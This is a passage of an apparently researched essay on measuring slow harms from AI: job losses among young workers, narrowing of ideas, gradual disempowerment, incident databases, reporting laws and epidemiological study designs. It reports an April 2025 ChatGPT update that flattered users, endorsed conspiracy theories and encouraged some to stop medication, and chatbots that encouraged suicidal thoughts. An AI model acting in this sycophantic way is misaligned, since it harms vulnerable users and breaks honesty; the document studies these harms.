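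Not all studies find an effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment in summer 2026, when they thought AI use at work might first be common enough to matter. Unemployment did not rise significantly among recent graduates compared with older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking. This result and those showing an effect could both be right, since a graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead is not unemployed.

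Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites one study in which sectors exposed to AI gained jobs up to 2024, and another in which exposed industries hired fewer young people right after ChatGPT's release. Some of that decline in hiring may have started before the release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October.

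### A moving baseline and other causes

The estimated loss also depends on the starting date. During the pandemic, young people's employment held up much better in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. By mid-2020 the gap had moved about 13 points in favour of the exposed occupations, compared with 2018–19. It has since moved about 30 points the other way. Measuring from mid-2020 therefore gives a fall of about 30 points, while measuring from 2018 gives about 17. Brynjolfsson and colleagues start in November 2022, when the gap was about back to its earlier level, which seems fair. They also point out that if the fall were only a return to normal, it should have stopped at that level.

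Vibration researchers had an easier task because the background rate of white fingers is unlikely to change much in three years, whereas youth employment can change considerably in that time without any new technology.

Fortune (2026) reports that critics have blamed higher interest rates, earlier overhiring by technology companies, and remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The 18-point gap between the most and least exposed occupations was almost unchanged when they controlled for interest rates. It fell to about 15 points when they controlled for remote work, and to 9 when they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation.

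The last result is hard to interpret because exposed occupations employ far more graduates. If language models are replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic disrupted students' education and left graduates less well prepared, the unadjusted figure attributes part of the pandemic's effect to AI. Occupations with many graduates and little exposure would help separate the two explanations, but no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates.

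A general slowdown in hiring could also produce much of the pattern, an explanation that *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) discusses. If all companies stopped hiring, the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink as its members turned 26, because few younger employees would replace them, while the group aged 35 to 40 would keep gaining people who turned 35 in their existing jobs. Young workers would seem to be targeted even if no employer had treated them differently.

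Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in earlier downturns. They used American government data to compare young and older workers in industries now exposed to AI and in other industries. By late 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 per cent relative to these comparison groups. Equivalent falls of 15 and 18 per cent, which chatbots cannot have caused, followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09.

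This is the strongest evidence against reading the recent fall as a sign of AI, but it does not rule AI out. In both earlier periods, older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs, whereas this time their employment seems to have held up. The recent fall is also unusually large for a period without a downturn, although its size depends on the method. In a second set of government data, the estimate drops from about 12 to 2 per cent if the calculation gives every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

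### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

Employers adopted AI at different times, which gives researchers a natural experiment. Suppose junior jobs fall from 100 to 88 at firms that adopt AI and from 100 to 95 at similar firms that do not. The estimated effect of adoption is the difference between the two changes, or −12 − (−5) = −7 jobs. If high interest rates eliminated five jobs in each group, the subtraction removes that loss from the estimate. The method assumes that junior jobs would have changed by the same amount in both groups without AI.

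Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied the résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment fell sharply at adopters compared with other firms, according to a summary by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). But a firm that creates such a post may also be reorganising in other ways that affect junior employment, and a firm whose staff use ChatGPT would count as a non-adopter if it had never advertised such a post.

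Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, measured adoption better. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, its users' average earnings and hours had changed by no more than 2 per cent compared with non-users. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

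The Danish study is the more convincing of the two, though its records end in December 2024 and much of the American gap opened later. It also shows how hard it is to find people unaffected by AI. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided the tools or training, about 40 per cent of workers had used one at work anyway, compared with 93 per cent where employers did all three. If using a chatbot changed some outcome by 10 per cent, comparing these two groups would show a difference of only about 5 per cent (10 × (0.93 − 0.40)).

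A firm whose staff don't use AI may still be affected by it. The firm competes with others that do use AI, and it may put off hiring trainees because it expects AI to do their work soon. If all employers did this, junior jobs would fall equally at adopters and non-adopters, and the estimated effect of adoption would be zero. The Danish result could therefore mean either that AI did not cause the decline or that it caused the decline across the whole market. Vibration from a grinder, by contrast, does not affect the hands of an office clerk in the next building.

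Comparing jobs within one occupation avoids some of these difficulties. Westby, Modestino and Cheng did this in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (2026), using a nearly complete record of American online vacancies. They found that after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for junior software developers fell by 14 to 15 per cent relative to those for senior ones, a larger fall than in related technical occupations. A slump in which companies cut junior jobs first could explain this, though one that affected all software jobs equally could not.

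A large employer could run a stronger test by introducing AI to its offices in random order. This would avoid the problem that firms that adopt AI differ from other firms. It would still miss any effect on the wider job market, which researchers could detect only by comparing whole regions or countries.

### Variety in writing and ideas

AI may also make people's work more alike. If 100 people each think of five story ideas with little overlap, the group has several hundred. If an AI assistant instead gives each person eight ideas, but mostly the same eight, the group loses nearly all its variety even though every writer has more ideas. This harms readers, who will never know which stories they missed.

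Experiments have found milder versions of this. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes one in which people who used ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas became more similar. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) also cites work in which AI help reduced the variety of content across writers. Language models produce less varied text than people do, according to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), which suggests that the narrowing could reinforce itself as users imitate the models and developers train new models on AI-written text.

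But *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which examined 44 years of papers from a leading conference on how people use computers, found little sign of the predicted narrowing. One measure of vocabulary range rose by 18.9 per cent, a measure of repetition fell by 12.7 per cent, and the variation in sentence length hardly changed. The only sign of narrowing was that papers from 2021 to 2025 shared about a tenth more four-word phrases than those of the previous decade, and some of the later papers came out before ChatGPT.

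These results are compatible with the experiments. A researcher can use AI for a first draft and then rewrite it, which an experiment on a single piece of text does not capture. Authors could also use a wider range of words to express a narrower range of ideas, which a vocabulary count would not detect.

Researchers often compare ideas by having a computer turn each text into a list of numbers and calculate how closely the lists match. According to *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), text length affects this measure, so if AI makes essays longer, their similarity scores may change even when their ideas are no more or less alike. There is fairly good evidence from experiments that AI can narrow a group's ideas, but little evidence yet that it has narrowed those of a whole culture.

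### Could people gradually lose control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many changes of this kind could together be catastrophic, and that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI system seizing power. The paper claims that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because these institutions cannot run without human work and thought. For example, a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive and cooperative.

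If AI did most of the work, institutions would have less reason to serve people, as happens in states that live on oil revenue. AI might also be better than people at pursuing goals that institutions already reward but that harm the public. The damage would spread, because companies could use their wealth to influence politics and culture. In the end, people might be unable to influence their own future or even secure basic necessities.

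One remedy is for governments to tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This is a good point about bargaining power, although voters who foresaw this could put legal limits on the state first.

The central premise, that AI will replace most human work, is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. The job losses measured so far, if AI caused them, affect one age group in some occupations. A lasting fall in labour's share would be a warning even if the economy were growing, because in their account the economy could thrive while people lost influence over it.

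Critics object that if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, people could ask them for warnings and for help in keeping control. Any disaster would then come from AI systems that disobeyed, or from a few people using obedient ones to take power from everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues answer that every system could follow its instructions and society could still drift away from what people want. This is plausible for an arms race, in which each government may see the danger and still be afraid to stop. It is less convincing for a single democracy, whose voters can change the rules while they still have power.

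Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, security breaches, surveillance and job losses, could build up and make one another worse. They would weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived caused a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this an "accumulative" existential risk, where an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or irrecoverable decline. Most accounts of such risks from AI instead involve a sudden, decisive event. Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical threshold lies, which makes the hypothesis hard to test, because any number of years without a collapse is compatible with it.

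Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast society repairs them. Suppose AI does one unit of damage a year, and society repairs a tenth of the existing damage each year. The total levels off at 1 / 0.1 = 10 units, so a society that can withstand 15 never collapses. But if the damage also weakens the courts and the press enough to halve the rate of repair, the total heads towards 20, which is more than the society can withstand. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either rate.

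Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar criticism of both accounts. They include feedback that worsens the harms but none that slows them, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects political conflict, organised resistance and differences between countries to redirect or even reverse the process. He also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

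This is a strong objection to treating either account as a forecast. It is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist, and argue that competitors would displace those who did. But they give no evidence that resistance would usually fail. Workers' resistance to vibrating tools sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. Indiana's stonecutters fought the air hammer but didn't get rid of it, while the union in Japan's national forests won strict limits on sawing time.

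Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to check whether people are losing influence. Governments could track AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI, and how much popular culture is made mainly by people. These measures could show a trend, but not how much influence is enough. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these societal systems have no outside reference point. Doctors could compare a stonecutter's hands with those of a man who had never used an air hammer, but there is no similar society without AI to serve as a control.

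## 2020 to 2026: attempts to record and count harms from AI

Official records included few cases of white finger even when the disease was common. Most harms from AI have no official record, so researchers rely largely on incident reports, nearly all of which come from the news. Each report describes one identifiable event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

### How the databases work

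*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best-known collections of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger collection with 9,218 incidents. Its software gathers clusters of news articles, and a language model identifies which of them describe incidents.

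Neither total is a count of harms. The OECD's software may treat articles that appear more than four days apart as separate events, so a long-running story can produce several incidents. The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of volunteers. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people, an average of about 40 each, most of whom sent in articles they had come across.

The databases are better for learning how harms happen than for counting them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the AI Incident Database to identify six ways in which AI causes harm. Many of the cases involved simple systems built for one purpose, which is a good reason not to regulate only the most capable models. CSET also treats the surge in recorded incidents as a sign that current ways of preventing harm may be falling short, but this is weak evidence because the count would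 also rise if more people used AI or journalists took more interest in it.

### Why slow harms drop out

A harm has to pass through six stages to be included in a database. Someone must be able to detect it, recognise that AI was responsible, record it, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The report must then reach the database and fit its definition of an incident.

Small obstacles at each stage compound. In an invented example, one kind of harm has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the six stages, and another has a 50 per cent chance. The first then has a 53 per cent chance of passing all six (0.9⁶), and the second has a 1.6 per cent chance (0.5⁶). If both kinds were equally common, the database would include the first 34 times as often as the second.

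A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is easily recorded, because the police attend, a regulator investigates and newspapers report it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No applicant can afford to challenge the model and no journalist hears of it. The lender eventually replaces it without anyone having identified the pattern.

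### Can statistics correct the counts?

California offers an unusual chance to test news-based counts because companies that test self-driving cars on its roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database.

Since 2019 the database had recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the companies had reported up to 22 collisions a month. The monthly counts of news incidents and collisions were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Allowing for delays in reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20.

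Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months into six phases adapted from the study of epidemics. These run from no known cases, through rare cases and rapid growth, to a high steady level ("endemic and unmitigated"), a lower steady level ("endemic and mitigated") and finally rare cases under effective control. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is

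κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.06,

where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is complete agreement.

The comparison is a little unfair to the database because it includes some crashes outside California and some in Teslas that a human driver was supervising. Newspapers also ignore minor crashes, so their coverage might still track serious ones. However, news reports should capture crashes better than other kinds of harm. If they cannot show whether crashes are becoming more common, they are unlikely to show whether people are gradually becoming dependent on chatbots.

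The same team tried to correct the counts for delays, growing use and media attention. Its test case was deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. No official count of these exists, so the team used a model of roughly this form:

expected incidents = exposure × e^(*a* + *b* × attention).

Exposure is the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and attention is the number of Google searches for deepfakes. The data determine *a* and *b*. If the programs become twice as popular and incidents also double, the estimated underlying risk stays the same. By this measure, the risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high through September 2025.

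Both adjustments are doubtful. Popularity among programmers is a poor guide to how many people are making deepfakes to deceive others. People also search for deepfakes because of real scandals, so removing the effect of attention may remove some of the harm from the estimate. Under the team's rules, the recent period fell in the "endemic and mitigated" phase, but the team labelled it "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk at a structural level.

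Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. They tried this on the self-driving data and identified, from news reports alone, when the company Cruise began and stopped operating in California. This is a weak test because they presumably already knew the company's history. But expert judgement does influence the public. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* reported it as the finding of a study.

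A slow harm may have no reports, and adjusting a count of zero for exposure or delay still gives zero.

### What the law required in December 2026

Laws can fill this gap by making companies report, as California does for collisions. The table covers the main duties specific to AI.

| Duty | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 | Would anyone report a slow harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: report serious incidents | Providers of "high-risk" systems | Formally in force, but apparently covers no system yet | Only if the provider tied it to an incident or malfunction |
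| EU AI Act, Article 72: monitor systems in use | Providers of "high-risk" systems | As above | The provider could find it, but only by choosing to look |
| EU AI Act, Article 55: report serious incidents | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | In force | Unlikely, for the same reason as under Article 73 |
| California, SB 53: report critical safety incidents | A handful of leading developers | In force | Almost certainly not |
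| New York, RAISE Act: report critical safety incidents | A handful of leading developers | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Almost certainly not |

The European rules are the broadest. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident to the national authorities as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that there is a "reasonable likelihood" that it did. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or ten days if someone has died. 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) lists death, serious damage to health and significant disruption of critical infrastructure among the outcomes that make an incident serious.

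It is less clear whether anyone has to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment and education, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment left the starting date of Articles 72 and 73 at 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include the ones that define which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty seems to be in force without yet applying to anyone.

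According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless the provider later modifies them substantially, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company's hiring tool that went on sale in mid-2027 and never changed could therefore stay exempt indefinitely. Such a tool would be unusually good for studying slow effects, because people would be exposed to the same system for years.

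Even when Article 73 applies, it will suit sudden failures better than slow harms. According to the law firm Hunton, examples of incidents and malfunctions in the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A tool that wrongly marks down one group of job applicants might qualify once someone had noticed the pattern. If a doctor lost a skill because an AI system worked well, the loss would probably not qualify, since nothing would have malfunctioned.

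The "reasonable likelihood" test is easier to meet than the one Britain applied to white finger in 1975, because it does not require proof in each case. But the provider makes the first judgement about its own product, and Article 73 does not require providers to look for harms they have not noticed.

Article 72 is more promising, because it requires providers to collect and analyse data on their systems in use whether or not anything has gone wrong. A provider could use this to check every year whether doctors still perform well without its system. However, Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how to analyse the data. The July amendment also dropped a plan for a compulsory standard template, and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

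Article 55 matters most for chatbots, since ordinary conversation is not on the high-risk list. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The July amendment did not delay it, according to the National Law Review. An accompanying code of practice also calls for these developers to monitor their models after release but again sets no method of analysis. If long use of a chatbot made a few users in a thousand more isolated each year, a company could comply with both the article and the code without finding out.

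California's and New York's laws are narrower still. Mengesha and colleagues write that both cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system. Developers have 15 days to report in California and will have 72 hours in New York, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). These deadlines make sense for an event such as the theft of a model, but it is unclear when they would start for a harm that builds up over five years.

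### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to measure trends without waiting for better reporting. They start from the point that a raw count mixes three things:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms reported.

Reports of harm from an AI system could rise from 10 to 60 in a year without the system becoming more dangerous. This would happen if three times as many people used it and journalists reported twice as large a share of the harms (3 × 2 = 6).

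To separate these factors, an analyst first writes a "monitoring question" that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm in two successive periods. The best source is a direct official count, then an estimate that combines several partial sources, then expert opinion. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate.

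A trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, and "receding" if both fall. It is "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, and "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each faces a greater risk. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the trend is unclassifiable.

### The chatbot and self-harm case

Their main example is the number of conversations each year in which a person in the United States sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025.

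The incident databases were of little use. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD's collection had eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore used a figure from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that rate to all the main chatbots, whose weekly users in the United States they estimated at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

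OpenAI had also tested how its models responded in such conversations. The researchers used these results to estimate that about 60 per cent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. They then added up the monthly totals.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesirable response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
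| Share with an undesirable response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The trend was therefore "mitigating", meaning that the number of bad responses grew, but more slowly than use. The researchers also ran a simulation that allowed the figures for harm to be off by a factor of about two and those for exposure by a factor of 1.5. It gave a probability of 59 per cent for "mitigating", 32 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 10 per cent for "escalating".

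The improvement is larger than the yearly totals suggest. In January 2024 there were an estimated 51,000 relevant conversations a week (0.15 per cent of 34 million), of which about 31,000 went badly. In December 2025 there were an estimated 365,000 a week, of which about 29,000 went badly. If the estimates are right, the weekly number of bad responses was slightly lower in December 2025 than in January 2024, although seven times as many people were using chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

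The absolute numbers are much less reliable than the trend. OpenAI tested its models on especially challenging conversations, so applying the results to all relevant conversations probably exaggerates the harm. This error cancels out when the two years are compared if it is the same in both. Differences between companies are a bigger problem for the comparison. OpenAI's share of use fell from about 80 to 60 per cent over the two years, and if its competitors' chatbots did not improve as much, overall risk fell by less than estimated. The risk from companion apps popular with teenagers may have followed a different trend.

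The exposure trend is almost entirely growth in the number of users, and the fall in risk comes from OpenAI's tests of its own products. Calling the result "mitigating" therefore mostly repeats what the company had reported. This approach is still better than counting news stories, which would have suggested that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

The method also works poorly for harms that take years to appear. Suppose a tool injures 1 per cent of its users, always three years after they start. A million people start in the first year, two million in the second, six million in the third and nobody after that. For the first three years, exposure grows quickly and there are no injuries. Over the next three years, there are 10,000 injuries, then 20,000, then 60,000, all among the same nine million users.

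The method would now classify the trend as "escalating", although the tool is no more dangerous than before, and the warning would come after all nine million people had started using it. Counting injuries by how long each person had used the tool would give the right answer, but it requires researchers to follow individuals. Mengesha and colleagues accept that incident reports are unsuitable for diffuse or private harms, and that these need surveys and data from companies instead.

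### Following the same people

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes studies of this kind. It borrows the distinction between ambient and personal exposure from air pollution research, which separates the pollution in a city's air from the amount each resident breathes in. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still have ambient exposure to AI, for example when it decides their insurance claim.

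Their example of a study of personal exposure, which nobody has yet carried out, concerns depression in teenagers. Researchers would recruit people aged 13 to 17 who had never been diagnosed with depression and record their chatbot use for 12 months by asking them and by logging the apps on their phones. They would then see who developed depression, defined as a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships.

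In a study like this, researchers ask all participants the same questions, including those who never use AI, so the results do not depend on anyone noticing a harm or blaming a chatbot for it. William Taylor used a similar method in the 1970s, when he examined the same forestry workers every January.

It would need to be large. Suppose 8 per cent of teenagers who hardly use chatbots develop depression within a year, compared with 10 per cent of heavy users. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group:

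*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200.

These rates are invented, but a quarter more cases of depression would be a serious harm, and a study of a few hundred teenagers would probably miss it.

Even a large study could make chatbots look harmful when they were not, because teenagers who are becoming depressed may turn to them for comfort. Excluding people with an earlier diagnosis would help only partly, because many have symptoms before they see a doctor. Asking about mood and chatbot use every month would give a better idea of which came first. The chatbots would also change during the year, and a teenager who never uses one may still be affected if her friends confide in chatbots instead of in her.

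Twelve months is also a short time in which to detect a slow harm. Parikh and colleagues suggest collecting evidence over longer periods more cheaply by adding questions about AI use to the health surveys that governments already run, which ask about diet and exercise. They know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health. People tend to misjudge how much they use their devices, as workers did with vibrating tools, so some participants would also need to share app logs. Even so, a few questions added now would give researchers in 2036 a baseline that they could not create later.

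### Pooling reports from users

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach. People affected by a particular AI system would report what went wrong to an organisation, which would analyse the reports together and act if it found a pattern. The organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. Dai and colleagues know of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI.

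Their model is the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. One report of a heart problem shows very little, since some vaccinated people would have had one anyway. Officials therefore look for problems reported unusually often after one vaccine. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Researchers later analysed the pooled reports and found that the extra risk was limited to younger men.

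Pooling matters because a complaints system can handle each case properly and still miss a pattern across cases. America's consumer finance regulator passes complaints to the banks, which must reply. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that has come from analysing them together.

Two episodes involving ChatGPT suggest that informal reporting picks up sudden harms more readily than slow ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated ChatGPT endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. Users posted so many examples online that OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week.

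At about the same time, people on Reddit described partners and relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. National magazines covered these accounts, but OpenAI took no comparably decisive public action. Dai and colleagues note that this problem was harder to fix because it did not come from a single update the company could reverse. They also suspect that long personal stories on Reddit were less persuasive than thousands of similar posts on Twitter. Both explanations seem likely and would apply to most slow harms.

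A formal reporting scheme could do better, especially if it accepted reports from family and friends, who may notice a gradual change before the user does. But someone still has to suspect the AI system. Workers who blamed their white fingers on poor circulation would not have reported the tool. Vaccine side effects are also easier to report because a vaccination has a date and many side effects appear within days, while three years of daily chatbot use provides no such starting point.

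### Searching the conversations

Developers hold the conversations themselves, so they can look for harms without waiting for reports. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out how people use Claude. It automatically groups similar conversations and has Claude write a description of each group. Staff can study these descriptions instead of reading people's private chats. The aim is to discover kinds of use that nobody had thought to look for.

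Randomly sampling conversations avoids much of the bias in news reports, since a dull conversation is as likely to be included as a shocking one. It could reveal, for example, that more people were asking for help with loneliness. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations that looked for risks to users' judgement shows that developers can also search for specific problems.

However, a slow harm may not be visible in any single conversation. A user who gradually stops writing anything without Claude may be becoming dependent on it, but each conversation may contain only a request to draft an email. To detect the change, the developer would have to link the same person's conversations over months or years, which gives up some of the privacy that grouping protects. The logs would still not show whether the person could write well unaided or had stopped seeing friends. They also exclude people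 who do not use the system. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

A better design would combine the two kinds of evidence. Volunteers could let researchers link their conversation logs to yearly interviews and tests of their skills without AI, and the researchers could ask people who do not use AI the same questions.

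### Who holds the evidence?

The AI Incident Database is open to anyone, so outsiders can check what it contains. The OECD's collection is also public, though users can download at most 100 results at a time. The companies own the more useful evidence, on how much people use each system and what happens in their conversations. Parikh and colleagues contrast this with pollution and medicines, where governments require reports that give researchers independent access to data. They call for compulsory data-sharing, independent audits and registers of AI exposure.

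Outsiders can sometimes collect their own data. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla had volunteers install software that recorded which YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. A similar project collected pay records from ride-hailing drivers and led to new legislation. Both projects relied on volunteers, so they are better at showing that a problem exists than at measuring how common it is.

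The AI Office has stronger powers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the July amendment put the Office in sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include the main chatbots. The Office can demand information, inspect premises, fine companies, order them to keep data, and appoint independent experts.

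These powers could prevent a company from deleting records that would reveal a slow harm. But the Office may use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act. It could use conversation logs to check whether a developer had reported a serious incident, but it probably could not give them to researchers studying depression. The Act also does not require companies or national authorities to publish incident reports, so outsiders may not be able to tell how many there are.

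## Which parts of the vibration model would work for AI

Several writers have compared AI to slow poisons such as asbestos, but nobody appears to have published a comparison with vibrating tools. Safe Work Australia lists vibration among the risks of AI and digital technology at work, but only because wearable devices can vibrate.

### Asbestos, forever chemicals and mental contaminants

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, compared machine learning to asbestos in 2019. He said it was everywhere "even though at no point did you explicitly install it", and that people might regret its hidden effects only when it was too late to remove it all (Berkman Klein Center's *What if AI in health care is the next asbestos?*). He repeated the comparison a year later and added that students had made Google's software identify a picture of a cat as guacamole by changing a few pixels (Berkman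 Klein Center, 2020). That shows how unreliable the software can be, but it is a poor example of a slow harm because anyone can see the mistake at once.

Asbestos is a good comparison for ambient exposure, because people may not know they have been exposed to AI, as when software reads a patient's scan. It is less helpful for attribution. Few people get mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, without having been near asbestos, so even a single case suggests the cause. Loneliness and forgotten skills are common without AI, just as white fingers are common without vibration, so a single case is weak evidence of the cause.

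Others have compared AI to PFAS, the "forever chemicals" used in raincoats and food packaging. The Center for Humane Technology's *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025) is a podcast interview with Rob Bilott, a lawyer who has fought chemical companies over PFAS for nearly three decades. Miranda Bogen's essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* develops the comparison. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont found that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence. Bogen warns that AI companies may also keep what they learn to themselves for years. The worry is reasonable, but the history of vibration injuries suggests that openness is not enough. The US government published Alice Hamilton's findings within weeks of her last visit, and stonecutters were still using the same kind of hammer sixty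 years later.

In *The silent accumulation*, Šucha (2026) calls AI a "mental contaminant". Regulators assess one system at a time, so nobody assesses the combined effect of the many "low-risk" systems a person uses in a day. These effects might add up, amplify one another, or stay negligible until total exposure passes some threshold. Although the word "contaminant" assumes harm, Šucha labels the long-term effects as speculation and explains what would count against them. He suggests that people who leave many decisions to AI may become worse at deciding in general. Evidence that they still decide well when they don't delegate would weaken this hypothesis.

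Brenner uses chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head, as a precedent for a possible syndrome caused by cumulative AI use. The approach closest to the vibration model is "algorithmic hygiene", which Sadowski (2025) proposes in *You vs. the Robot Factory*. It would extend the methods that workplace safety specialists already use. Sadowski argues that these specialists can assess an AI system's effects without understanding how it works. For instance, if software controls a factory's ventilation, an inspector can still test the air.

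### Why a small effect is harder to find

White finger was easy to detect in groups because vibration made it much more common. The table compares Bovenzi's stone workers with an invented case in which AI use raises the prevalence of some common problem from 10 to 12 per cent. The group sizes give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, as in the example of depression in teenagers.

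| | White finger in stone workers | Invented harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence with exposure | 30% | 12% |
| Prevalence without exposure | 4.3% | 10% |
| People needed in each group | About 30 | About 3,800 |
| Relative risk | 7 | 1.2 |
| Probability of causation | 86% | 17% |
| Extra cases per million exposed people | 257,000 | 20,000 |

One doctor could examine 60 stone workers in a few days, while the AI study would need about 7,600 people. The total harm would still be large, with 24 million extra cases if the same increase in risk applied to all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

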